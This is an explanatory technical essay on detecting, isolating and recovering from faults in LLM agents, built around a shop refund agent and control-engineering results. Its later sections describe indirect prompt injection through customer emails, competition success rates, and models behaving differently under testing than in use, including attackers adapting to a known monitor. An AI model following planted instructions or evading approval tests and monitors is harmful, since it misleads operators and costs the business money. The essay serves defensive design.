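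The shop can add more of the difficult requests it knows about, such as gifts, partial returns and emails in Portuguese, and report separately how often the models fail together on them, but it can't sample kinds of requests it has never received. If it starts selling lamps in sets next month, with a policy that doesn't cover one broken lamp in a set, every model may refund the whole set. The shop can't use last year's refunds to estimate how often that would happen, or to predict how the models would handle an email written to make them all fail at once.

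## Finding the faulty part and choosing the response

An alarm at the action gate shows that something is wrong with a refund but not which part of the agent caused it, and the right response often depends on the cause. Running the model again may help if it misread the email, but not if the order database holds a false price of $56, because the model will get the same price again.

### The fault signature table

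To isolate a fault, engineers use a table with a row for each residual, a column for each fault, and a mark wherever the fault should move the residual. The marks in a column are that fault's signature. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes isolation as finding the signature that matches the observed pattern of residuals that have moved.

Suppose the shop splits the refund agent into four components:

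- The email reader extracts the quantity and the reason from the customer's message.
- The order lookup fetches the item's price.
- The policy check picks a rule, such as full price for a damaged item or half price for one the customer no longer wants.
- The amount calculation multiplies the price, the quantity and the rule's percentage.

The gate runs three checks. It compares the amount with a second agent's amount, which that agent reaches by handling the whole request separately and taking prices from the product catalogue. It recalculates the amount from the values the components recorded. It also compares the order's prices plus delivery with the card charge.

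| Check | Email reader | Order lookup | Policy check | Amount calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent's amount | X | X | X | X |
| Recalculation | | | | X |
| Card charge | | X | | |

If the first two checks trigger, the calculation is at fault, and if the first and third trigger, the lookup is at fault. The email reader and the policy check have identical columns, so the gate can detect a fault in either one but can't distinguish between them. For example, if the agent outputs $20 for the cracked lamp instead of $40, the reader may have recorded "no longer wanted" as the reason, or the policy check may have applied the half-price rule to a damaged item.

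To separate them, the shop needs a check that responds to only one of the two. It could have another model read just the email, and compare the quantity and reason with the reader's:

| Added check | Email reader | Order lookup | Policy check | Amount calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading of the email | X | | | |

All four columns now differ, but identifying a policy fault still depends on the new check finding no discrepancy. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) defines a fault as isolable from another if some residual responds to the first and not to the second. By that definition, a reader fault is isolable from a policy fault, but not the reverse. If the second reading repeats the reader's mistake, only the second agent's amount will differ, and the pattern will wrongly indicate a fault in the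 policy check.

A fifth check would fix this. Ordinary code could compare the chosen rule with a fixed list of rules for each recorded reason, and only a policy fault would affect the result. (The shop might then let the code choose the rule itself.) Each component would have its own check, so the gate could also isolate several faults at once, a property that *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) calls strong isolability.

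Identical columns also occur in real machines. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) lists eleven faults in a turbocharged engine. With the seven original residuals, three pairs of faults had identical columns, and one fault disturbed no residual. Adding four residuals separated two of the pairs and made the undetected fault detectable. Both faults in the third pair disturb all eleven residuals, so they still have identical columns.

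A signature table shows the best that isolation could achieve. *A Realistic Simulation Testbed of A Turbocharged Spark-Ignited Engine System* (2020) points out that this kind of analysis ignores the size and shape of faults, errors in the model, and disturbances. The refund table also has no columns for the checks. If the second agent is wrong, the first check will trigger even though all four components worked. Isolation can also pick the wrong part when faulty parts agree, as the frozen sensors did near Perpignan.

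### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Researchers who build groups of LLM agents have a similar problem, which they call failure attribution. They try to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed run. They usually define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The standard benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method tested on it identified the faulty agent in 53.5% of cases and the faulty step in 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

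Results improved considerably in 2026. EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), traces the error back from the final answer, picks up to four candidate steps, and has a model judge whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the points where one step uses information from another and judges whether it used that information correctly. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models to name the faulty step.

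Who&When has two parts, 58 mostly long logs from a hand-crafted system and 126 shorter ones from automatically generated systems.

| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
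| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

EMFA and BLADE worked without the correct answer to the task. The Claude percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 hand-crafted logs and 63 generated ones. If so, 39.3% would mean 11 correct out of 28, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 59%. Claude's lead over EMFA on that measure could then easily be due to chance.

More complete logs also make the faulty step easier to find. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs that include both. Step accuracy on these runs was 30%, compared with 17% when they removed the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy to 33.3%. These figures are for methods that had the correct answer to the task, and the best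 method without it reached 27.6%.

Injected errors are much easier to locate than natural ones. In the agent system Magentic-One, BLADE found the faulty step in 80.9% of runs where researchers had injected an error, but in only 31.0% of natural failures. The two sets of logs also differ in other ways, so injection may not explain the whole gap.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the control engineers Naagarajan and Streif (2026) question what such scores measure. They studied agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step, including about 2% of those in the shop. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and by convention the label marks the point where it did so,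 usually near the end. A rule that always picks the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time without any information about what happened in the run. The same rule did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind. Several published systems still had a clear advantage on other benchmarks, but the methods Naagarajan and Streif tested gained nothing on runs where the agent gave up.

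### Why this is harder than isolating a sensor

Errors in an agent spread through the text that its components share. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly calculates that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and this mistake goes into the final answer. Similarly, if the email reader mistakenly writes that two lamps broke, the calculation and the reply to the customer will both use that number. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that many of GPT-5.1's predictions of the faulty step named a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the one that submitted the answer.

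The components also have no fixed equations. The signature table works because a fault in one component always disturbs the same residuals, but an LLM that calculates the refund may also have the email in its context, so it may correct the reader's wrong quantity on one request and repeat it on the next. Guo and colleagues had to use a model to estimate which steps depended on which. Those estimates alone changed step accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points. Judging how each agent had used its information added another 2.4 to 3.4 points.

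The decisive step may look normal, and people may disagree about which step it was. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent approves it. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. The failure would belong to the first agent under the Who&When definition, because correcting the invented fact would also have saved the run. Even with written rules, annotators working separately agreed only moderately well about the step (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and somewhat better about the agent (0.72).

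The shop can avoid much of this difficulty if its components pass each other fixed fields instead of prose and the calculation never receives the email. The code then determines which errors can reach which component. The shop should also log every component's inputs.

#### Diagnosis before the action

Most attribution methods start from the complete log of a run known to have failed. The prompts in *CoLFA* (2026), for example, include the outcome. But *ASCon* (2026) also has a prompt for detecting failures during a run, using only the steps so far. The action gate has no outcome to use, because the payment hasn't happened yet.

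A method that finds the right step about half the time is too unreliable to choose repairs automatically. But the gate only has to distinguish between faults that need different responses. If a reader fault and a policy fault would both send the refund to an employee, confusing them doesn't change the response. Developers can use the slower methods afterwards to decide what to fix.

### Choosing a response

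The gate and its operators can respond to a fault in seven main ways. The choice depends on whether the action can be undone, how much time there is, and how much is known about the fault.

| Response | Action | Time | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Any whose expected loss is below the cost of a hold | None needed | Little or no sign of a fault |
| Retry | Not yet taken | Seconds | Probably a random error |
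| Switch source | Not yet taken | Seconds | Faulty component known |
| Roll back | Already taken, but reversible | Before other changes depend on it | Result is wrong, cause may be unknown |
| Reduce authority | Small or reversible ones continue | Days | Many cases affected, cause unknown |
| Hand to a person | Costly or irreversible | Minutes or hours | Unclear |
| Stop | Irreversible, with harm continuing | Too little for a diagnosis | Serious fault, and stopping is safe |

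**Retrying** recovered up to 45% of failures in Dubey's study. The agent should repeat only the reading, and the gate should limit retries, because each one is another chance for the checks to miss a wrong answer. If a model makes the same mistake every time and the checks have an independent 10% chance of missing it on each attempt, the mistake has a 41% chance of getting through within five attempts.

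**Switching source** requires isolating the fault. If the pattern points to the order lookup, the gate can take the price from the catalogue instead. If it points to the email reader, the best new source is the customer, who can say how many lamps broke.

**Rolling back** requires restoring both the agent's context and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where some actions have no workable inverse. If the shop deletes a refund from its ledger but leaves the agent's context alone, the agent will continue as if the refund existed. If the shop resets only the context, the agent may enter the refund twice. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use.

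When an action has no exact inverse, a second action may compensate for it. Some agent systems prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order after a failure, a database technique that *POLAR* (2026) traces to 1987. The shop can reverse a ledger entry this way, but once the customer has the money, the shop has to ask for it back. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and is even rarer for outside effects such as payments.

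Developers can't rely on a tool's own label to tell them whether its effects are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated the reversibility of 536 tools on a five-level scale. The tools' own labels differed from these ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The ratings are uncertain too, since they matched only 75 of the 148 that an AI-assisted reviewer approved. Their experiments with files and databases showed that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since. A shop with a dozen kinds of action can classify them by hand and should save the old record before each change.

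**Reducing authority** keeps the service running while people look for the cause. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's authority by its level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot may use a dimly lit corridor only below a set speed. If the shop's CUSUM shows a rise in refunds for whole orders, it could lower the limit for automatic payments from $100 to $10 until developers find the cause.

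**Handing the case to a person** is the usual choice when a wrong action would do serious harm and the cause of the fault is unclear. That person needs the original email as well as the agent's record, because a misread quantity looks normal in the record. **Stopping** the whole agent makes sense if, for example, refunds are going to strangers. It requires very little diagnosis, but someone must have confirmed beforehand that stopping is safe.

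### A simple guard over a complex component

All of these responses require something that can overrule the model. Safety engineers often use a small, well-understood guard to override a complex component that nobody can fully verify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue for this arrangement because testing can cover only a fraction of the situations a trained network will encounter. In their example, automatic emergency braking needs only a simple sensor such as radar and a few equations for how a car moves, so engineers can give strong evidence that it works within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

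A guard checks a proposed action against a picture of the world, so its reliability depends on where that picture comes from. In a self-driving car, trained networks build the main picture from camera and laser data. If the networks miss a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same picture will approve driving straight ahead, however carefully engineers have verified its code. Bloomfield and Rushby see two solutions. Engineers can find a way to assure the main picture, or they can give the guard a simpler one of its own, which radar can provide.

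The refund gate gets the sender's address and the card charge from outside the model, so a misreading by the model can't affect either. But the quantity comes from the model's own record, so the gate can't check it independently without something like the tick-box form for damaged items.

Simple guards can also do harm. Emergency braking may trigger when the car was already about to steer around the obstacle, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a third system between the main system and the emergency system. For example, if the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A middle system with a different trained model might classify the object earlier as a possible hazard and change lanes. Engineers can't fully assure the middle system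 either, but it only has to reduce how often the emergency system is needed.

At the shop, the middle system could be a second model that reads the email. When it disagrees with the first, the gate could send the customer a question instead of rejecting the refund. Ordinary code would still limit the refund to the order total as the final check.

### When refusing is unsafe

Most guards for LLMs can only block an output. Blocking works for a refund because the money stays with the shop while an employee looks at the case. But suppose a customer writes at 4 p.m. to cancel an order that ships at 5. If the guard holds the cancellation overnight, the order will ship. It would be safer to pause the shipment, because an employee can restart it in the morning.

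Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build a guard around this idea, using a method from control theory. Their guard has a monitor, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for switching between the model and the fallback. The monitor estimates

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

Here ℓ is the margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Each way of acting from now on has a smallest margin that would ever occur, and V is the largest of these. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guard has to step in while V is still positive, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

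One of their examples shows how easily a monitor can miss that moment. A shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart of seven items, and it can remove at most five of them before checkout. If it does nothing, it buys the whole cart for $469.89. Here only the total at checkout counts, so V is $50 minus the lowest total the agent can still reach. The last column shows that lowest total, calculated from the published prices, after each of the unguarded agent's removals.

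| Removal | Price of item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| First | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| Second | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| Third | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| Fourth | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| Fifth | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal made failure unavoidable by a margin of 99 cents. It also lowered the total, so a monitor that judged each step separately would have approved it. Pandya and colleagues' guard, a small language model trained on the outcomes of simulated runs, finished the same cart at $40.94. Over eight carts, the guard stayed within budget seven times, compared with five for the unguarded agent. But GPT-4o also stayed within budget seven times, without special training.

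The driving tests are stronger evidence. A simulated car moved at a constant speed while a model steered it past obstacles. Under the trained guard's steering, the car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. With GPT-5 prompted to act as the guard with minimal reasoning, it reached the goal in 39.5%. Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that could only stop the run. This monitor had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it detected danger, which isn't possible with a real car. The car reached the goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a recovery policy helped little, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and often triggered too late for any recovery.

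This guard is a trained model, so it isn't an assured guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. It was also overconfident and identified only 56% of the actions its fallback could not recover from. Training it requires a simulator that reports real consequences, and a shop has no such simulator of its customers. The shop can still write down a safe fallback for each kind of action, such as holding a payment, pausing a shipment or freezing an account.

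### A worked system from process plants

*From Detection to Action*, the June 2026 study of LLM agents that plan recoveries in process plants, combines most of these elements. After conventional monitoring detects the fault, one LLM agent chooses a state for the plant to move to, and another chooses the pump, valve or control settings that should get it there. If the proposal fails the simulation and rule checks, the agents receive the specific violation and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over.

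The researchers tested two small, older models on simulations of two plants.

| Plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Four mixing tanks | 60 of 60 runs | 51 of 60 runs |
| Chemical reactor | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

The published results for the tanks list five faults with ten runs each, a total of 50 runs, not 60. The scores were 50 of 50 and 41 of 50. For the reactor, the researchers counted a run as a failure when the agents used up their five retries and the fallback took over, even if the plant kept running.

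Retrying with feedback often failed to correct GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. With a worn main pump, the model always switched on the equipment it needed, but it often switched on the worn pump too, and feedback corrected only 44% of the runs that needed correction. With the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, it succeeded in four of ten runs, and feedback corrected none of the other six. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs with the same valve fault, usually after about two retries.

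In one reactor fault, deposits reduced the cooling system's ability to remove heat, and the temperature kept rising even with maximum cooling. Feeding in less material lowered production but kept the reactor stable. Leaving the settings unchanged would have let the reactor overheat.

Average times from fault to recovery ranged from about 33 to 52 seconds, which is fast enough for slow-changing tanks but far too slow for machines that need a response in milliseconds. The study also assumes that the monitoring system has already located the fault. The researchers warn that validation and retries can't compensate if the faulty component hasn't been identified, because the model may keep proposing plausible actions that don't apply. The simulator also can't test a recovery from a fault that nobody has modelled.

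## When an attacker chooses the fault

An attacker has a reason to look for faults that nobody has modelled. In 2000, a disgruntled employee got into the control network of a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, took over 150 pumping stations and released a million litres of untreated sewage over three months. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to argue that safety mechanisms built for accidental failures cannot detect deliberate attacks, which is too strong as a general rule. According to the same survey, ordinary fault detection easily catches attackers who understand the computers but not the physical process. Attackers who understand both are harder to catch.

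### Random faults and chosen faults

One of the checks on the shop's refunds missed 10% of faulty records. That rate is an average over the faults that happened to occur. If a dishonest customer finds one wording that gets past the check and uses it on 50 orders, the check misses all 50. A second check that independently missed 10% of faults would cut misses of random faults to 1%, but it would do much less against someone who can keep rewording an email until it passes both.

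The cost rule for the threshold has the same weakness, because it lets most $5 refunds through. A customer who notices this can ask for many $5 refunds, and the error rate the shop measured last year then no longer applies.

If the shop assumes some limit on what the attacker can reach, it can still work out how much harm the worst possible fault would do. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, limit only the number of sensors the attacker controls, and assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The false readings can have any size and follow any pattern.

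Older tools don't fit the problem of faults chosen by an attacker. Robust control assumes that disturbances are bounded, and stochastic control assumes that they follow a known probability distribution, but an attack need not satisfy either assumption. Fault detection usually needs a residual for each way the system can fail, and if an attacker may control any nine of 20 sensors, there are 167,960 possible combinations. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) adds that some classical filters require advance knowledge of how the fault signal behaves, and that others cannot detect certain attacks.

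### The half-of-sensors limit

Suppose the tank has four thermometers without any noise, and an attacker may control two of them. They read 60, 60, 75 and 75. Two explanations fit:

| | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Thermometer 3 | Thermometer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| If the water is at 60 °C | Honest | Honest | False | False |
| If the water is at 75 °C | False | False | Honest | Honest |

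Any program that estimates the temperature, regardless of its computing power, receives the same four numbers in both cases. It must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one.

The proof works for any number of sensors, q, if the attacker can control s of them and s is at least half of q. The sensors can then be divided into two groups, neither larger than s. If one group reads a and the other reads b, the true value could be a, with the second group under attack, or b, with the first group under attack. If s is less than half of q, the sensors not under attack are always a majority, as in the 2f + 1 rule for voting.

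Fawzi and colleagues proved a more general version for systems that change over time and have sensors for different quantities. If an attacker can corrupt s sensors, the state is recoverable only if every pair of possible states would produce different readings on more than 2s sensors. The factor of two appears because the attacker could make two states look the same by corrupting one set of s sensors in the first state and another set of s in the second. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues found the same factor when the attacker can also change the commands sent to heaters and valves.

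A sensor adds protection only if its reading depends on the fact being checked. The shop's price list, order record and card charge would be the same whether one lamp or two had broken. Only the customer's email would differ, so the shop has a single sensor for the number of broken lamps and can't tolerate an attack on that sensor.

Noise makes recovery harder even when most sensors are honest. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) considers three noisy sensors, one of them under attack. The two honest sensors no longer agree exactly, so there is no majority of matching readings. The method tests each pair over a long period and accepts a pair if its readings scatter around a joint estimate about as much as noise alone would produce. Every pair contains at least one honest sensor, which keeps the estimate close to the truth. The accepted pair may still include the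 attacked sensor, but only if its false readings do little more damage than noise. The shop can't use this method for a single refund, because it gets only one email rather than a long series of readings.

### What the 2025 result adds

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, presents two methods that can recover the exact state when half or more of the sensors are under attack. To illustrate the idea, suppose three of five thermometers are under attack and the five readings are 60, 60, 66, 71 and 75. The other two thermometers are accurate, so the true temperature must appear at least twice, which means it is 60.

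For a system that changes over time, the first method leaves out each group of s + 1 sensors in turn, calculates the state from the rest, and looks for a result that occurs at least q − s times. In Liu's example, where four of six sensors were under attack, the method produced six candidate states, and the two that matched were correct. The second method keeps the candidates whose later changes follow the system's equations.

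Four conditions apply:

- The readings contain no noise.
- The same sensors are under attack throughout.
- The remaining sensors still determine the state after the removal of any s + 1 sensors, for the first method, or any s, for the second.
- The attacker doesn't make false candidates agree with each other or, for the second method, follow the system's equations.

The last condition matters most. If the five thermometers read 60, 60, 66, 75 and 75, the method fails because two temperatures each appear twice. With five thermometers in one tank, an attacker can cause this by making two of them report the same number. Liu argues that such agreement would be very hard to arrange because the attacker would need exact knowledge of the system and would have to solve a set of equations, which may be true of a complicated machine.

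Liu describes the earlier limit as too conservative, but the two results answer different questions. The earlier work asked when recovery is certain whatever the attacker does. Liu also gives a condition for certain recovery, which is

C(q, s + τ) < 2 × C(q − s, τ)

where τ is the number of extra sensors left out. The method then keeps m = q − s − τ sensors, and the condition is the same as requiring C(q − s, m) / C(q, m) to be more than one half. That ratio is never larger than (q − s)/q, so the condition can hold only when s is less than half of q. The certain guarantee therefore stays inside the old limit. Beyond it, the methods can correct accidental faults and poorly coordinated attacks. Even that is less useful for refunds, since models that misread an email tend to return the same few wrong amounts.

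### Acting on several possible states

Even beyond the limit, the readings rule out most states. The four thermometers leave two possibilities, 60 °C and 75 °C. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the list of possible states is finite if the system would remain observable after losing any s sensors. The paper's controller looks for an action that is safe for every state on the list. For the tank, it would add only as much heat as is safe at 75 °C.

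A follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), points out that the candidate with the most support may be the attacker's. Its method drops a candidate only if more than s sensors contradict it, because at least one of those sensors must be uncompromised.

If four readings of a refund are $40, $40, $80 and $80, and two may be false, the shop can pay $40 now and hold the other $40. That doesn't overpay whichever amount is correct, though a customer owed $80 has to wait for half of it. If the readings disagree about the order number, no payment is safe for both orders, so the gate has to hold everything.

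### How much harm stays below the threshold

An alarm threshold limits the faults that can go unnoticed, so it limits the harm they can do. It can't eliminate that harm, because a threshold low enough to catch every fault would also flag ordinary variation.

The CUSUM on whole-order refunds shows how large the remaining harm can be. Its running total S never falls below zero, so with z for the day's excess in standard deviations and k for the allowance,

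S_t ≥ S_(t−1) + z_t − k

Adding this up over n days, starting from zero, gives

S_n ≥ (z_1 + … + z_n) − nk

If there has been no alarm, S_n is at most the threshold h. Therefore

z_1 + … + z_n ≤ h + nk

The left side is the total excess that can go unnoticed. The first term on the right is fixed, and the second grows every day.

Suppose the shop makes 100 refunds a day and 20 of them normally cover the whole order. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or four refunds. With k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, as before, the unnoticed excess over 30 days is at most 3.5 + 15 = 18.5 standard deviations, or 74 refunds. At $40 each, that is $2,960. Honest customers' requests also vary from day to day, but this variation averages to zero, so the limit applies to the attacker's refunds on average.

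The table compares this CUSUM with two alternatives that also raise a false alarm about once every 200 days. The daily threshold flags any day more than 2.58 standard deviations above normal. Without any check, the attacker could turn all 80 of the other daily refunds into overpayments.

| Days | No check | Daily threshold | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 3.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
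| 1 | $3,200 | $413 | $640 | $936 |
| 30 | $96,000 | $12,384 | $2,960 | $2,096 |
| 365 | $1,168,000 | $150,672 | $29,760 | $15,496 |

The daily threshold allows the least harm on the first day but by far the most over a year, because it doesn't carry each day's excess over to the next. A smaller allowance k reduces the loss from a slow attack but increases the loss from a sudden one. No setting in the table brings the yearly loss near zero.

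*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) derives limits of this kind for physical systems. It assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the system and the detector completely and can alter every sensor. The result depends on whether errors fade. If a tank keeps 90% of any temperature error from one minute to the next, an attack that adds one degree a minute can never push the temperature more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 degrees off. In a system where errors grow on their own, an unnoticed attack can increase the error without limit. Overpaid refunds neither fade nor grow, so the shop's loss rises in a straight line.

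A second test can further limit the harm an attacker can do. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check on whether the residuals look random, since noise falls on both sides of zero. An attacker can then no longer push the residuals steadily in one direction without being detected, although some harm remains possible.

### Shared inputs as a single point of attack

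The half-of-sensors limit is about the number of sensors an attacker controls. But if three language models all read the same email, an attacker could mislead all three through that email without controlling each model separately.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model that reads the text as part of its work follows them. If the planted text adds the same error to every model's reading, the differences between the readings stay at zero, as they did with three readings of $80. Three models that agree for this reason count as only one independent sensor.

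*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better. The competitors also had an advantage over most real attackers, because they could read the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for.

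A rate of 0.5% would be fairly low for a random fault, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 600 for a 95% chance of at least one success at that rate, and 34 at a rate of 8.5%. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

Using models from different companies gives only partial protection. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time. Suppose an email fools one of the shop's three models and has a 44% chance of fooling each of the other two, independently. A majority vote then fails if it fools at least one of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.56², or 69%. If all three models must agree, the probability falls to 19%. The wrong votes would match, because the planted text can name the amount. A requirement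 for agreement is therefore worth having, but 19% is a poor defence against somebody who can send another email. (Some attacks do stay with one model. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 that worked on the open-weight model Qwen and on none of the closed models.)

Giving each model a different document doesn't necessarily help either. Checking the email against the tick-box form for damaged items catches a model that misreads an honest email, but the customer fills in both, so a dishonest customer can put the same false claim in each. Two sources are independent against an attacker only if the attacker can't write to both. To work out how many independent sources it has, the shop should therefore count the people who can write to them rather than the models that read them.

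A customer may also lie about how many lamps broke. In that case the model has read the email correctly, and the shop has an ordinary fraud problem that no check on the model can solve.

### Models that respond to being checked

An outsider can plant text that gives a model instructions, and the model may otherwise work normally. An attacker can warm a thermometer with a match but can't give it instructions. A different problem arises if a model's own behaviour depends on whether somebody is checking it. A thermometer reads the same on the test bench as it does in the tank, but such a model may behave differently in testing than in use.

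*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) compared simulated banking agents with and without outside interference that began only after they had passed an approval test. Security violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the interference and in none of 191 tasks without it. The result shows what an approval test can miss, but it doesn't measure how often models change their behaviour on their own, because Singh added the interference deliberately.

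As with the four thermometers, no analysis of the observations can distinguish a sound system from one that will change later, because both produce the same observations during the test. A longer or stricter test doesn't help if the change comes afterwards. Suppose a sound system passes the test 95% of the time, approval allows 1,000 unchecked refunds, and the error rate then rises from 1% to 20%. The expected number of extra wrong refunds is 1,000 × 0.19 × 0.95, or about 180, for any test with that pass rate.

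### Defences that do not depend on random faults

Some of the checks in earlier sections never relied on faults being random, and these keep most of their value against an attacker.

The first is to compare the output with records the attacker can't write. A planted instruction can change the amount every model returns, but not what the payment service charged to the card. An email's sender address is much weaker evidence because people can forge it, so the shop might require customers to log in before they ask for a refund. Logging in adds work for honest customers, and the shop has to maintain a separate connection to each record.

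The strongest objection is that the records often don't contain the fact in dispute. The shop could have customers return the broken lamps and let the warehouse count them, but this adds postage and several days to a $40 refund. An insider may also be able to alter the records, as the sewage case suggests. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a check on one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, an email filter won't detect that somebody has changed a price in the database, so the shop needs a check in both places.

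Limits on the actions a single output can trigger still protect the system when every detector fails. The gate already blocks refunds larger than what the customer paid. If the payment service also returns money only to the original card, the most a dishonest customer can get is a free order, however persuasive the email. The drawback is that unusual but honest requests, such as a goodwill payment above the order total, have to wait for an employee.

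Chu counters that harm can come from a series of actions that are each within the rules. Fifty refunds of $90 all pass a $100 limit and add up to $4,500. The shop can also limit the day's total, which caps the loss from any combination of payments. But then an attacker can use up the allowance in the morning, and honest customers have to wait until the next day.

Continued checking after approval removes the unwatched period that follows an approval test. Singh proposes a monitor that counts violations and permanently stops the agent when there are too many. Whatever the attacker does, the number of violations above a reference rate stays below a limit that grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, more slowly than the CUSUM's linear limit. With a reference rate of 1% and a 5% chance of stopping a sound agent, Singh's formula gives a limit of about 133 excess wrong refunds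 in 1,000, and 269 in 4,000. These limits are too loose for the shop to rely on alone.

The monitor also needs data on which outcomes were wrong. Singh's simulations supply this automatically, but the shop would have to pay employees to recheck refunds. If the employees relied on the same email as the model, a convincing lie would fool them too. If they rechecked only a small random sample of refunds, the monitor would take longer to stop the agent.

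A monitor is useful only if somebody can withdraw the agent's authority when the monitor raises an alarm. In Singh's live test, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and its current total. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, but stopping early also reduced the number of tasks carried out from 24 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. So most of the improvement came from doing less work, and the rest from fewer violations per task. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without interference, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 6%.

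Withdrawing the refund agent comes too late to prevent the violations that set off the alarm, and the shop can't easily recover money that has already reached a customer. It also gives attackers a way to disrupt the shop, because they can send emails that are meant to be caught until the monitor shuts the agent down. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues recommend designing systems to keep their essential functions running at a reduced level during an attack. For the shop, that could mean that employees approve every refund until somebody has found the cause. The shop needs to keep enough trained employees for this even when the agent is working perfectly.
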